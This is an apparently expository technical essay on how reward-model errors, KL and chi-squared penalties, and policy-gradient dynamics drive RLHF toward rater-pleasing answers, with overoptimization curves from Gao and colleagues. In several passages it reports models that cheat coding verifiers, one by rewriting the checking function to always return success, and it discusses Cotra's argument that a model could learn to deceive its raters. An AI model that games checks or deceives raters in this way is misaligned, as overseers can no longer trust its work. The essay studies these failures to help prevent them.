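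### Errors that depend on the answer

Kwa and colleagues doubt that errors are independent of true value in practice. The rewards they tested looked light-tailed, and if errors are both light-tailed and independent, heavy optimization shouldn't lower the gold reward. Gao and colleagues found that it does when the reward model is small. Kwa and colleagues acknowledge, though, that the OpenAI reward models used in that study might have heavier tails than the public ones.

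Very high reward can fail to bring very high true value even if errors average zero at every level of true value. In one of the paper's examples, true value is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1. Answers within one standard deviation of the mean receive errors with a standard deviation of 2, while the reward is exactly right for all others. A very high reward then almost always belongs to a mediocre answer with a large positive error, because exceptional answers are far rarer. The paper says the average true value approaches 0 as reward increases. The limit should be 1, because the error-prone answers with the highest true value need the smallest errors to reach a given reward. Either way, the average true value doesn't grow without bound.

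Systematic rater error breaks independence more directly, because it favors a recognizable kind of answer. Suppose a well-informed rater would prefer the honest answer 90:10 on Rater A's difficult prompts, so that its true value is 2.20 higher. Rater A's labels put the rater-pleasing answer 0.85 ahead, so the error for that answer must be about 3 units higher than for the honest one. The error takes only two values, so its tails are about as light as possible, but the larger error always belongs to the worse answer. At a β of 0.1, average true value on these prompts falls by 2.13, and it falls further if the penalty is weakened.

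How strong the relationship must be depends on how widely errors vary. If true value and error are jointly normal with standard deviations σ_V and σ_X and a correlation of ρ, the optimum changes average true value by

σ_V × (σ_V + ρσ_X) / β

When rater errors vary twice as much as true value and their correlation with it is below −0.5, training reduces true value at every β. The KL penalty then affects only the size of the reduction.

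### Accurate on average

A reward model can also have a low average error and still produce a bad policy, because training changes which answers the policy gives. Suppose a reward model is exactly right except on one answer in 10,000, which it overrates by 5. Its average error on the starting policy's answers is 0.0005, and a test on 1,000 of them would miss the flaw about nine times in ten. If the overrated answers are actually 2 units worse than the rest, the reward model still scores them 3 units higher. At a β of 0.1, a margin above 0.92 is enough to make them the majority at the optimum. With a margin of 3, nearly every answer there is an overrated one, and the average error is about 5.

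Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2024), in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*, show what limits this growth. Let ε² be the reward model's mean squared error on the starting policy's answers, and let C be the average of π(y)/π₀(y) over the new policy's answers. The new policy's average error is then at most of the order of

√(C × ε²)

In the example, ε² is 0.0025 and C is about 10,000, so the bound is 5, which equals the actual error. The KL divergence is only 9.2 nats, because it averages the logarithm of the ratio instead of the ratio itself.

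### Replacing KL with chi-squared divergence

Since the ratio controls the error, Huang and colleagues propose penalizing it directly. Up to a constant factor, C − 1 is the chi-squared divergence:

χ²(π ‖ π₀) = Σ π(y) × π(y)/π₀(y) − 1

If a policy goes from giving an answer one time in ten to giving it every time, the KL divergence is 2.3 nats and the chi-squared divergence is 9. For an answer that starts at one time in 10,000, the values are 9.2 and 9,999. Chi-squared divergence is also large in the heavy-tailed construction above, where it is about 100 million for the policy with a KL divergence of 0.0003 nats.

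Huang and colleagues' χPO changes one line of DPO so that it applies both penalties. If rewards span a range of R, a KL penalty alone can let an answer's probability grow by a factor on the order of exp(R/β). The combined penalty limits that factor to the order of 1 + R/β. In the example with overrated answers, it would keep the share of those answers at about 0.3 per cent when β is 0.1.

The combined penalty protects less against rater-pleasing answers that are already common. On Rater A's difficult prompts, at a β of 0.1, it reduces their optimal share from 98 to 7 per cent if they start at 1 per cent, but only from 99.8 to 62 per cent if they start at 10 per cent. Like a KL penalty, it also holds back good answers that start out rare.

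Huang and colleagues prove that, given enough comparisons, χPO trains a policy that does nearly as well as any policy whose answers the starting policy gives reasonably often. The number needed depends on how well the starting policy covers that other policy, not the worst policy that training could reach. The proof assumes that rewards are bounded, the network can represent the optimum, and raters' choices follow the Bradley-Terry model applied to the true reward. Rater A violates the last assumption. With her labels, the theorem's "true reward" is whatever she prefers, so the guarantee covers errors from limited data but not her bias.

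The researchers compared χPO with DPO by training a one-billion-parameter model to summarize Reddit posts. The figures are win rates against a baseline, as judged by GPT-4o.

| β | Passes over the data | χPO | DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 1 | 56.5% | 55.8% |
| 0.05 | 4 | 48.0% | 38.0% |
| 0.005 | 1 | 50.6% | 14.7% |
| 0.005 | 4 | 51.6% | 0.5% |

The two methods performed about equally well at the best settings in this test, but χPO tolerated a small β and extra training much better.

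Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, reach a similar recommendation without assuming that the learned reward becomes accurate. They require only that the proxy and true rewards have a positive correlation, r, on the starting policy's behavior. With each reward measured in its own standard deviations under that policy, they prove that

true gain ≥ (1/r) × [proxy gain − √((1 − r²) × χ²)]

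If r is 0.6 and a policy has a chi-squared divergence of 1, the true reward must improve once the proxy has gained more than 0.8 standard deviations. A developer needs an estimate of r to use the bound, and the theorem doesn't guarantee that any policy will reach that threshold.

The bound also applies only to the average across prompts. On Rater A's difficult prompts alone, the correlation is −1, so the theorem gives no guarantee. Her rewards could correlate well enough across all prompts for the guarantee to hold even while the policy gave worse medical answers, as long as it improved enough on other prompts.

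In Laidlaw and colleagues' RLHF experiment, a larger reward model supplied the true reward. The starting policy scored 16.37, and training without a penalty reduced this to 9.16. With each penalty at its best weight, training with KL reached 16.81 and training with chi-squared reached 16.94. The 0.13 difference is less than the standard deviation across KL runs (0.27), so most of the benefit came from using a penalty, not from which one was used.

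The quantities a penalty compares can matter more than the formula used to compare them. RLHF normally penalizes changes from the starting policy in the probability of each action. For an agent that acts over many steps, small changes can add up and lead to very different situations. In a simulation of insulin dosing, a policy stayed close to the starting policy's typical doses but let glucose drift far outside the healthy range. Penalizing changes in the situations reached, as well as the actions taken, worked much better there. For a chatbot giving a single answer, the two approaches are equivalent.

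### A poor or moving anchor

Every penalty of this kind keeps the policy close to its starting point, on the assumption that the starting point is safe. Sharma and colleagues' results from before reinforcement learning suggest that some starting policies already flatter users. If 60 per cent of a starting policy's answers are rater-pleasing and raters are indifferent, the optimal policy still gives rater-pleasing answers 60 per cent of the time.

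The penalty can then limit how much good raters can correct the policy. To reduce that share to 5 per cent, honest answers would need a reward 0.33 higher than rater-pleasing ones at a β of 0.1, and 1.67 higher at a β of 0.5. A penalty strong enough to contain Rater A's bias therefore also makes existing flattery harder to remove. Laidlaw and colleagues' guarantee has the same limitation, since it covers only improvement over the starting policy.

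If developers train in rounds and use each round's final policy as the next round's anchor, the penalty restarts from zero each time while earlier changes remain. If the margin stays the same, each round adds Δ/β to the log-odds, so k rounds have the same effect as one round with the penalty weight divided by k. The table shows the effect on Rater A's difficult prompts, with a starting share of 1 per cent and a β of 0.5.

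| Round | Rater-pleasing share | KL divergence from the round's anchor (nats) | KL divergence from the original policy (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 0.04 | 0.04 |
| 2 | 23% | 0.18 | 0.53 |
| 3 | 62% | 0.35 | 2.19 |
| 4 | 90% | 0.20 | 3.81 |

No single round moves the policy far, but after four rounds nine in ten answers are rater-pleasing. Measuring divergence from the original policy would reveal the drift. Penalizing that divergence would limit the drift, but it would also limit how much the later rounds could improve the model.

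### Training without a KL penalty

Some recent training recipes have no KL penalty. Many of them build on group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which compares several answers to the same prompt. Standard GRPO includes a KL penalty for moving away from an anchor model, which *BFS-PO* (2026) describes as usually the model before reinforcement learning. *DAPO* (2025), an open recipe from ByteDance and Tsinghua University for training models to reason about mathematics, removes the penalty.

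DAPO (Yu et al., 2025) trains a reasoning model without a KL penalty. It argues that RLHF is meant to change a model's behavior without moving it far from where it began, whereas learning to reason at length can require a large move. It also replaces the reward model with a program that gives 1 for a correct final answer and −1 otherwise, because policies tend to exploit reward models. The paper's breakdown of improvements covers five other changes, so it doesn't show how much removing the penalty helped.

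Other work on reasoning also omits the KL penalty. *QwenLong-L1* (2025), which trains models to reason over long documents, drops it to encourage exploration. *UloRL* (2025) follows DAPO in dropping it for very long outputs. In its main experiments, *Not All Tokens Learn Alike* (2026) sets the KL weight to zero and checks answers by matching them against a reference. *How Deep Can LLMs Learn to Reason?* (2026) also uses DAPO with exact matching, and its objective has no KL term.

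These recipes don't show that preference training can do without the penalty, because a program that matches strings doesn't reward a confident tone, though it can reject a correct answer written in an unexpected form. *Unpacking DPO and PPO*, which studied preference training, kept the penalty. Commercial practice is harder to establish because developers don't always publish these details. The DAPO team complained that leading laboratories had concealed key parts of their reasoning recipes.

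DAPO still limits individual updates. Once a token's probability has risen by 28 per cent since the latest batch of answers, raising it further no longer improves the objective. But each new batch resets the starting point to the current policy's probability. At 28 per cent per batch, a token could go from a probability of 1 per cent to 50 per cent in about 16 batches.

The distinction between checked and rated tasks matters most when one training run mixes them, as the final stage of DeepSeek R1's training did, according to Lambert. If developers kept β at zero for the rated tasks, the threshold would also be zero. Only the amount of optimization would then limit how common rater-pleasing answers became wherever raters favored them.

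## How the number of samples and training steps changes the outcome

With two possible answers, exact updates and no KL penalty, any positive margin will eventually make the rater-pleasing answer win. The size of the margin affects only how long that takes. Real runs stop after a limited number of steps, though, and each step uses only a sample of the policy's possible answers.

### Two speeds of selection

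A language model gives each possible output a number called a logit, and the softmax function turns logits into probabilities. If there are only two possible answers, one rater-pleasing and one honest, the log-odds of the rater-pleasing answer equal its logit minus the honest answer's logit.

Plain softmax policy gradient changes each logit in proportion to its effect on average reward. If p is the current share of rater-pleasing answers, average reward is the honest answer's reward plus pΔ. A small increase in the rater-pleasing logit raises p by p(1 − p) times as much, so that logit grows at a rate of Δp(1 − p). The honest logit falls at the same rate, and the log-odds therefore grow at a rate of

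2Δp(1 − p)

Natural policy gradient measures the size of a step by how much it changes the policy's distribution rather than its parameters. *Elementary Analysis of Policy Gradient Methods* (2024) shows that each step multiplies an answer's probability by exp(η × advantage) and then rescales. Here η is the step size, and the advantage is the answer's reward minus the policy's average reward. The advantages of the two answers differ by Δ, so the log-odds grow at a constant rate of Δ.

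The difference between the methods is an extra factor of the answer's own probability. Hennes, Morrill and colleagues (2019), in *Neural Replicator Dynamics*, point out that this factor makes softmax policy gradient very slow to raise the probability of a rare action. Integrating the two rates gives the time for the rater-pleasing share to reach one half. With L = ln[(1 − p₀)/p₀], the times are

natural gradient: L / Δ

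softmax gradient: (L + sinh L) / Δ

For a rare answer, the softmax time is roughly 1/(2Δp₀). The table uses Rater A's margin on difficult prompts, ln(7/3) or about 0.85.

| Starting share p₀ | Time to one half, natural gradient | Time to one half, softmax gradient |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2.6 | 7.8 |
| 1% | 5.4 | 64 |
| 0.1% | 8.2 | 600 |
| One in a million | 16.3 | 590,000 |

The time units depend on the learning rate and differ between the columns, so only the scaling can be compared. Making the answer ten times rarer adds about 2.7 units to the natural-gradient time but multiplies the softmax time by almost ten.

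The time rater-pleasing answers take to reach a majority is inversely proportional to their margin under both natural gradient and softmax gradient, so a fixed training time implies a minimum margin. In a run of 100 units, rater-pleasing answers that start at a 1 per cent share need a margin of 0.05 to reach a majority under natural gradient and 0.54 under softmax gradient. If they start at 0.1 per cent, they need margins of 0.07 and 5.1 respectively.

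Under natural gradient, stopping early has the same effect as a KL penalty. Training for time t multiplies each answer's starting probability by exp(t × reward) and rescales, which gives exactly the penalized optimum with β = 1/t. A run of 5.4 units therefore corresponds to a β of about 0.18, the value at which Rater A's preferred answers reach half of the affected prompts.

Practical algorithms match neither case exactly. Standard GRPO divides each answer's distance from its group's average reward by the group's standard deviation. If there are only two possible scores, that standard deviation is proportional to the margin Δ, which therefore cancels out. With large groups, the log-odds then grow at a rate of 2√(p(1 − p)) however small the margin is. The share takes about 10 units of time to reach one half if it starts at 1 per cent, and about 32 if it starts at 0.1 per cent. The margin matters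 again if scores also vary for other reasons, because that variation accounts for most of the standard deviation.

### Best-of-n and the upper tail

Best-of-n has no training steps, so only the number of samples matters. *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* (2024) derives its KL divergence from the starting policy. Let u be the fraction of the starting policy's answers that score below a given answer. For a random answer, u is uniform between 0 and 1. For the best of n, its density is n × u^(n−1), and averaging the logarithm of that density gives

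KL = ln n − (n − 1)/n

The divergence grows slowly. It is 3.25 nats for 69 candidates and 8.21 for 10,000.

If every rater-pleasing answer scores higher than every honest one, a rater-pleasing answer wins whenever the sample contains one. A sample of n answers contains at least one with probability 1 − (1 − p₀)ⁿ, where p₀ is the starting share of rater-pleasing answers. This probability passes one half at n = 69 when p₀ is 1 per cent and at n = 693 when it is 0.1 per cent. As with softmax gradient, the amount of optimization needed is roughly proportional to 1/p₀, but here the size of the margin makes no difference.

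The KL formula overstates the divergence when there are only a few distinct answers. If there are two possible answers and choosing among 69 candidates raises the rarer one's probability from 1 to 50 per cent, the true divergence is 1.61 nats, about half the formula's value. *Theoretical guarantees on the best-of-n alignment policy* (2024) gives an upper bound that accounts for each answer's starting probability, and in this case the bound is 1.96 nats.

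Scores usually vary within each kind of answer, and the winner comes from the top of the range. The next table shows how often a rater-pleasing answer wins, assuming that scores are normally distributed, honest answers have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and rater-pleasing answers initially make up 1 per cent of answers.

| Candidates n | Always scores higher | Mean 0.85 higher, same spread | Mean 0.5 lower, twice the spread |
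|---|---|---|---|
| 69 | 50% | 5% | 5% |
| 1,000 | over 99.9% | 11% | 27% |
| 10,000 | over 99.9% | 16% | 76% |

When honest answers outnumber rater-pleasing ones 99 to 1 and both groups' scores are equally spread out, a 0.85 higher average for rater-pleasing answers has little effect, because some of the many honest answers also score very well. It would take on the order of 100 million candidates for the top-scoring answer to be rater-pleasing half the time. If the scores of rater-pleasing answers are more spread out than those of honest answers, rater-pleasing answers can come to dominate as the number of candidates grows, even with a lower average score.

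### Answers that training never sees

If a kind of answer has probability p₀ in each sample, the probability that it never appears in N samples, and so never gets reinforced, is (1 − p₀)^N, or about exp(−Np₀). In a run of 31,000 samples, like the InstructGPT example, a one-in-a-million answer would have a 3 per cent chance of appearing. It would take about three million samples to have a 95 per cent chance of seeing it at least once.

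Even after an answer appears, variation in the other scores can hide a small margin. If scores within each kind have a standard deviation of σ, the margin is two standard errors from zero after about

4σ² / [p(1 − p)Δ²]

samples. With σ = 1 and a share of 1 per cent, that is about 560 samples for a margin of 0.85 and about 40,000 for a margin of 0.1. Training doesn't wait for statistical significance, and its sampled updates point in the right direction on average. But over a short run, chance can push the share of a rare answer down as easily as a small margin can push it up.

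Sampling also reduces the advantage of faster methods. *Understanding the Effect of Stochasticity in Policy Optimization* (2021) proves that an algorithm that commits too quickly has a positive probability of drawing one inferior answer so many times in a row that it never samples the others again. If 1 per cent of answers are rater-pleasing, the first 100 samples contain none of them 37 per cent of the time, so such an algorithm could settle permanently on honest answers by luck. It could also settle on a rater-pleasing answer for prompts where honesty earns more reward.

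Fast updates are also noisier. Morrill, Bowling and colleagues (2022) explain in *Interpolating Between Softmax Policy Gradient and Neural Replicator Dynamics* that a sampled update has to count an answer with a 1 per cent probability 100 times to make up for how rarely it appears. Softmax policy gradient also multiplies the update by the answer's probability, which cancels this correction. This reduces the noise, but it also slows the learning of rare answers.

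*Stochastic Gradient Succeeds for Bandits* (Mei, Zhong et al., 2024) proves that softmax policy gradient converges to the best action with probability one when the set of actions is fixed, even with a constant step size. An action's probability never shrinks faster than in proportion to 1/t, where t is the number of training steps, and this is slow enough that every action keeps being sampled. *Small steps no more* (2025) extends the result to any constant step size. An answer with a positive margin therefore still comes to dominate under sampling if time is unlimited, but these theorems don't establish how common rater-pleasing answers will be when a real run stops.

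Experiments on coding tasks, where programs check the answers, show that a model's starting point and training procedure affect whether and how often it cheats. In *Countdown-Code* (2026), a model with 3 billion parameters learned to cheat through reinforcement learning alone, reaching a cheating rate of about 60 per cent. A model with 7 billion parameters learned to cheat only after earlier fine-tuning had introduced the behavior, but then reached about 96 per cent. The smaller model changed the target number to match its answer, while the larger one rewrote the checking function so that it always returned success.

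In *SimHack*, Deng, Bie and Ponomareva (2026) trained models with 0.6 and 4 billion parameters on programming problems with known loopholes. Across 325 training runs, they recorded the first step at which at least half of the sampled answers exploited a loophole. Runs that started with a higher rate of cheating did not always reach this point earlier. The timing also depended on the learning rate, the order of the problems and the number of answers sampled per problem.

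Sampling more answers per problem made cheating take over sooner. One likely reason is that larger groups are more likely to include rare kinds of answer. If a kind makes up 1 per cent of answers, a group of 16 has a 15 per cent chance of including it, and a group of 64 has a 47 per cent chance. Moving from easy to hard problems also made cheating worse. Deng and colleagues put the same problems in a better order and trained for 96.6 per cent longer before cheating took over.

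Takeover time also varied by chance. Using the median takeover time of five runs to predict that of five more runs with identical settings gave an average error of 23.5 per cent, so a formula based only on p₀ and Δ can't give the exact step at which a particular run will change. The experiments also used verifiers with loopholes rather than raters with biases, so the results support the general account of timing but don't measure how quickly a preference for confident answers takes hold.

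### Growth with no margin, or a negative one

Within a limited run, an answer can gain ground without having the highest reward. Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026), in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, study a verifier that gives a reward of 1 to every correct answer and also to some wrong ones, which they call hacks. The margin between a hack and a correct answer is zero, yet the hacked share of accepted answers can still grow. Its log-odds change at a rate of

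a(1 − a) × [leakage + q × D²]

where a is the share of answers that the verifier accepts, q is the hacked share of those, and D is the distance between the gradients that make hacks and correct answers more likely. The second term is never negative, because hacks contribute more to each update as they become more common. Leakage is positive when the changes that favor correct answers over rejected ones favor hacks even more.

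If hacks, correct answers and rejected answers each had an independent logit, leakage would be −1 and D² would be 2. Hacks would then gain on correct answers only if they already made up more than half of accepted answers. With the same independent logits, natural gradient would leave the ratio of hacks to correct answers unchanged at a margin of zero. In a neural network, the same parameters affect many answers, so leakage can be positive and a rare hack can gain on correct answers. For example, learning to give complete, fluent answers instead of broken ones might increase the frequency of persuasive wrong answers faster than that of correct ones.

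A rater-pleasing answer can take over temporarily even when its margin is negative. In *Delightful Gradients Accelerate Corner Escape*, Mei and Osband (2026) train a policy with exact softmax gradients on three actions with rewards of 1.0, 0.9 and 0.1 and initial probabilities of 1, 5 and 94 per cent. If these represent an honest answer, a rater-pleasing answer and an irrelevant one, the margin is −0.1, so the policy eventually favours the honest answer. But it first moves toward the rater-pleasing answer and needs more than 7,000 iterations to escape.

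The cause is again that each answer's logit update is multiplied by the answer's own probability. The rater-pleasing answer is five times as common as the honest one and scores far above the initial average, so its logit grows faster. Its advantage stays positive as long as irrelevant answers keep the average reward below its own. Near the point where the rater-pleasing answer dominates, the honest answer's logit grows faster than the rater-pleasing one's only if honest answers are at least four times as common as irrelevant ones. The honest answer's probability can therefore fall before it rises. *On the Global Convergence Rates of Softmax Policy Gradient Methods* (2020) allows for this by distinguishing starting policies that always lead the best action's probability to increase from those that may not.

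Natural gradient shortens this phase but doesn't remove it. From the same starting point, the rater-pleasing share peaks at about 68 per cent after 7 units of time, and the honest answer overtakes it after 16. Mei and Osband propose a different update that gives little weight to rare answers with below-average rewards. In a limiting version of this update, the time needed to escape from near a bad answer grows only with the logarithm of how many times more common that answer is than the best one. This guarantee can fail when answers share parameters, but the method still escaped faster in their test with a small neural network.

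### When reward errors are harmless or helpful

*When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (Shang, Strauss and colleagues, 2026) uses the same dynamics to classify mistakes in a reward model. It considers a single prompt with a finite set of answers, each described by a list of features. If the features of different answers don't overlap, an answer's logit grows at a rate equal to its probability times its advantage. Otherwise, similar answers also push each other's logits up or down.

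Some errors do little harm because of where they fall. If a reward model gives a bad answer too much reward but still scores it below the starting policy's average, training will generally make the answer less common anyway. An error also matters little if the answer is very rare, provided training is short. Let Z be the set of answers with incorrect rewards, E the largest error and B the length of the longest feature list, measured as a vector. Training on the flawed reward and training on the true one produce policies within a total variation distance of ε up to time T if

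π₀(Z) ≤ 2ε / [E × exp(10B²T)]

Total variation distance is the largest difference between the probabilities that the two policies give to any set of answers.

This guarantee weakens quickly as training continues. If E and B are both 1, the bound guarantees that the policies stay within 0.05 of each other only if the starting probability is below about 1 in 220,000 for one unit of training, or about 1 in 5 billion for two. The bound is conservative because it covers answers that share features. With two independent answers and a margin of 1, softmax gradient would need about 110,000 units to raise an answer from 1 in 220,000 to 5 per cent, while natural gradient would need about 9. An answer's rarity therefore protects against reward errors only if the algorithm reinforces rare answers slowly.

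The main theorem concerns mediocre answers, which score above the starting average but below the best answer. If the best answer is rare enough, a common mediocre answer can delay learning it arbitrarily long. Giving the mediocre answer a very low reward prevents this delay, so an incorrect reward can train a better policy than the true reward does in the same time. For example, a policy might often tell someone with a sore throat to "see a doctor", which is acceptable but less useful than explaining when antibiotics help. A rater who was too harsh on the vague answer could help the policy learn the better one sooner. The same harshness would also help the policy learn a confident, wrong answer sooner if that answer had the highest reward.

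The delay is at least of order p^(−14/13), where p is the best answer's starting probability. Without the mediocre answer's reward, the time is at most of order 1/p. The difference between these times can be arbitrarily large, but the ratio of the bounds grows slowly, doubling only when the best answer becomes about 8,000 times rarer. The theorem also requires the mediocre answer to start with more than 88 per cent of the probability. Mei and Osband's three-action example shows that a trap can form from a much lower share, though it is only a single case.

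Overlapping features change the length of the delay. If training that favors the mediocre answer lowers the best answer's logit, the delay is longer, and the policy may never reach the best answer. If the two answers are similar, learning one can help the policy learn the other.

Shang and colleagues point out another harm that follows from this theorem, in which a bad answer that the reward model scores as mediocre slows training even though the best answer still has the highest reward. A rater's bias may therefore do damage without producing a positive margin, if it lifts a common rater-pleasing answer above the average while a better answer is still rare.

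The experiments tested the theory on four language models, each trained with 13 reward models, using a separate reward model as the standard. The usual measure of a reward model counts every pair it ranks in the wrong order. A modified measure ignores a wrong ranking if the reward model scores every rejected answer below the policy's average. The modified measure usually predicted improvement better, but the correlation stayed below 0.4 and was sometimes negative. Giving less weight to errors on improbable answers did not help consistently. Those errors may be harmless in theory, but ignoring them did not explain why accurate reward models sometimes train poor policies.

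Another test used GRPO to train a model to follow two instructions at once. When one instruction was much easier at the start, giving half the reward for following either one could leave the model following only the easier one, while rewarding only full success let it learn both. When the two were about equally easy, both reward schemes tended to work. In some exceptions, partial rewards succeeded and all-or-nothing rewards failed, so the model's initial chance of following each instruction doesn't by itself determine the outcome.

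The theorems assume exact gradients, a single prompt and a policy whose logits are linear functions of its features. None of these assumptions holds when training a language model. The experiments suggest that mediocre answers can still be a problem in that setting, but they don't show how often raters' mistakes cause this problem.

### Could training settle on honesty first?

One objection to Cotra's argument is that a policy might become honest before it learned to exploit its raters. Gradient descent is a local search, so skill at deception should improve gradually, and raters would catch many of the clumsy early attempts. If those attempts earned less reward than honesty, training would discourage deception before the policy became skilled enough to earn more reward by deceiving. A developer could strengthen this effect by adding tests designed to elicit deception or by using expert raters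 on randomly chosen prompts.

The margin for deception would start negative and become positive only once the model was skilled enough. How well the early penalty works depends on the algorithm. Suppose attempts at deception start at 1 per cent and have a margin of −0.85 for 100 units of time. They would practically disappear under natural gradient, but would fall only to 0.37 per cent under softmax gradient, because its updates weaken as the attempts become rarer. If the margin then turned positive, the attempts could grow again.

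The argument also assumes that a model must practice deception to become good at it. A model could instead learn about psychology and persuasion from honest tasks, such as correcting people's misunderstandings, and start deceiving raters only when it was likely to succeed. Even if skills grow continuously, they could grow very quickly, especially in a model that also learns through memory between updates.

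In the *Appendices* to her post, Cotra writes that expecting a powerful model not to do whatever earns the most reward amounts to claiming to know "a particular way in which gradient descent is consistently suboptimal". She would want to see researchers correctly predict such failures many times. For example, they might show that a model can recognize red, then reward it for approaching red objects and correctly predict that it will approach purple ones instead. She expects most people to find such results hard to produce, and she doubts that researchers can learn much about more capable models from experiments on models too weak to understand their own training.

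Her appendix also suggests how rare behavior could get past the early barrier. If a model manipulated its reward just once, even as an experiment, the next update would strengthen whatever led to that behavior. A later penalty might not fully reverse that change.

The work on mediocre answers partly meets Cotra's challenge. It identifies a specific way softmax gradient fails to find higher reward, predicts when this will happen and confirms the prediction in small experiments. But the failure favors common answers over rare ones, whether or not they are honest. It would protect honesty if honest answers were common and successful deception was rare, but it would favor flattery if flattery was common and frank correction was rare. Longer training or a faster algorithm would weaken the effect in either case.

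## What overoptimization curves measure

A developer who doesn't know the margins in a reward model can still optimize against it and see when the answers start to get worse. The curve of answer quality against the amount of optimization often rises and then falls. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) made the first systematic measurements of this curve, and many later experiments copy its design. A model judges the answers in that design, so the curve gives only indirect evidence about drift toward pleasing human raters.

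### A simulated rater

Gao and colleagues used a 6-billion-parameter reward model from the InstructGPT project in place of a human rater. They scored pairs of answers to the same prompt with this "gold" model and labeled the higher-scoring answer as preferred. They then trained proxy reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters on up to 90,000 of these labels. Finally, they optimized a 1.2-billion-parameter policy against each proxy, using best-of-n or PPO, and scored its answers with both the proxy and the gold model.

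The labels contained no misclicks, so the proxies' errors came from their limited size and data and from inaccurate predictions on unfamiliar answers. The researchers rescaled the gold scores so that the starting policy's scores had a mean of zero and a variance of one, which makes a gold reward of 1 one standard deviation above the starting average.

### Two curves and their peaks

The experiments measured optimization by the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy:

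d = √KL(π ‖ π₀)

For small changes to a policy, KL divergence grows with the square of the change, so d behaves more like an ordinary distance. The gold reward closely followed one formula for best-of-n and another for reinforcement learning:

best-of-n: d(a − bd)

reinforcement learning: d(a − b ln d)

Here a describes how fast the gold reward rises at first, and b describes how strongly further optimization holds it back. Both depend on the method and the reward model. The derivative of the gold reward is a − 2bd for best-of-n and a − b − b ln d for reinforcement learning. Setting it to zero to find the peak gives the following results.

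| | Best-of-n | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| Distance d at the peak | a/(2b) | exp(a/b − 1) |
| Gold reward at the peak | a²/(4b) | b × exp(a/b − 1) |
| Distance d at which the whole gain is lost | a/b | exp(a/b) |

One of the paper's charts labels a/(2b) as the maximum gold score, but that is the distance at which the maximum occurs.

With invented values of a = 1 and b = 0.2, best-of-n would peak at a distance of 2.5, which is a KL divergence of 6.25 nats. Reaching this peak takes about 1,400 candidates and raises the gold reward by 1.25. Losing the whole gain would take about 200 billion candidates, so best-of-n is unlikely to end up worse than the starting policy in practice.

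Reinforcement learning is more sensitive to b. If a is 0.3 and b is 0.1, the peak comes at 55 nats. Reducing b to 0.09 moves it to 106 nats.

Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data from up to 1,000 candidates (about 6 nats), and it then correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000 (about 10 nats). Their formula for reinforcement learning can't be right very close to the starting policy, because its slope there is infinite, but the alternatives they tried fitted or extrapolated less well.

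KL divergence is a poor way to compare best-of-n with reinforcement learning. Lambert estimates in his course lecture *Over-Optimization and RLHF's Bad Reputation* that reinforcement learning uses about ten times as much KL divergence as best-of-n. Best-of-n only selects among the starting policy's own answers, so its divergence grows slowly with n. Each reinforcement learning step changes the policy produced by the previous one, and without a KL penalty the divergence grew roughly with the square of the number of steps. When Gao and colleagues plotted gold reward against proxy reward instead, the two methods looked much more alike, although reinforcement learning reached a higher peak.

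### What moves the peak

Larger proxies made the gold reward peak later and higher. For best-of-n, the coefficients a and b both changed smoothly with the logarithm of the proxy's size. For reinforcement learning, the same value of a fit proxies of every size, and only b fell as size increased.

More data also helped, but only above a minimum of about 2,000 comparisons. Below that, proxies of every size predicted the gold model's choices barely better than chance, and optimizing against them achieved little. Four passes over 2,000 comparisons were no better than one, while a single pass over 8,000 different comparisons, the same amount of training as the four passes, was much better.

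The size of the policy mattered less than the researchers expected. A policy with 6 billion parameters gave better answers from the start and gained less from optimization than one with 1.2 billion. But both had almost the same gap between proxy and gold reward, and the gold reward peaked at almost the same KL divergence. These results give no sign that a more capable policy exploits a reward model sooner, though they cover only two sizes. The researchers also warn that the trends might not hold for a policy capable of deliberately manipulating its reward model, which neither of these was.

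A KL penalty acted like early stopping, in that a larger penalty weight made training settle at a smaller divergence. At any given divergence, the penalty raised the proxy reward but left the gold reward unchanged, which widened the gap between the two. Gao and colleagues therefore set the weight to zero in their other experiments, though they caution that the penalty's effect may depend heavily on training settings.

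### Selecting on noise

Even a reward model with purely random errors overstates the quality of the answers it selects. Suppose the proxy reward is the gold reward plus an independent error, and both are normally distributed with a mean of zero. Let their standard deviations be σ_V for the gold reward and σ_X for the error. Gao and colleagues prove that answers with a proxy reward of s have an average gold reward of

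s × σ_V² / (σ_V² + σ_X²)

If the variances are equal, the fraction is one half, so answers with a proxy reward of 3 have an average gold reward of 1.5, and the rest of their score is luck. If both standard deviations are 1, the best of 1,000 answers by proxy reward has an average proxy reward of about 4.6 and an average gold reward of about 2.3. Selecting by gold reward instead would give an average gold reward of about 3.2.

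Noise of this kind can't make the gold reward decline by itself. The fraction is always positive, so a higher proxy reward always means a higher expected gold reward, and each additional candidate still helps. More noise only makes the curve rise more slowly. Since the gold reward did fall in the experiments, Gao and colleagues conclude that the errors must have violated the assumptions, as heavy-tailed errors would, or that something else also contributed.

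They think the main cause was answers unlike those in the proxy's training data. If longer answers were better throughout that data, a proxy might keep rewarding length well after extra length stopped helping. On this interpretation, independent noise lowers a, while failures on unfamiliar answers account for most of b. The experiments didn't test the two causes separately.

The difference affects what developers can gain by retraining the reward model during a run. Suppose they divide a run of total distance d into k equal stages and train a new proxy on fresh labels before each one. If the coefficients stay the same and the distances add up, the reinforcement learning formula predicts that the final gold reward will be higher by b × d × ln k. Retraining would recover some of the loss that b describes, but none of the loss that noise causes by lowering a. The prediction must fail for large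 enough k, because the predicted gain grows without limit.

### Drift that looks like progress

Because the gold model stands in for the rater, these curves can't show where the rater is wrong. Gao and colleagues call this the main limitation of their work. Labelers may choose answers that only appear to be what they want, and the experiment can't detect this.

One of the paper's examples illustrates the problem. The prompt was a riddle: what is full of holes but still holds water? The best of 10 answers, according to a small proxy, was "A sponge", which is correct and had a gold reward of 0.48. The best of 100 was about a tornado and had a gold reward of −0.34. The best of 30,000 described a pothole as a weakness that lets water in and damages passing vehicles. Its gold reward was 0.55, higher than the correct answer's. A curve for this riddle alone would show the change from sponge to pothole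 as an improvement.

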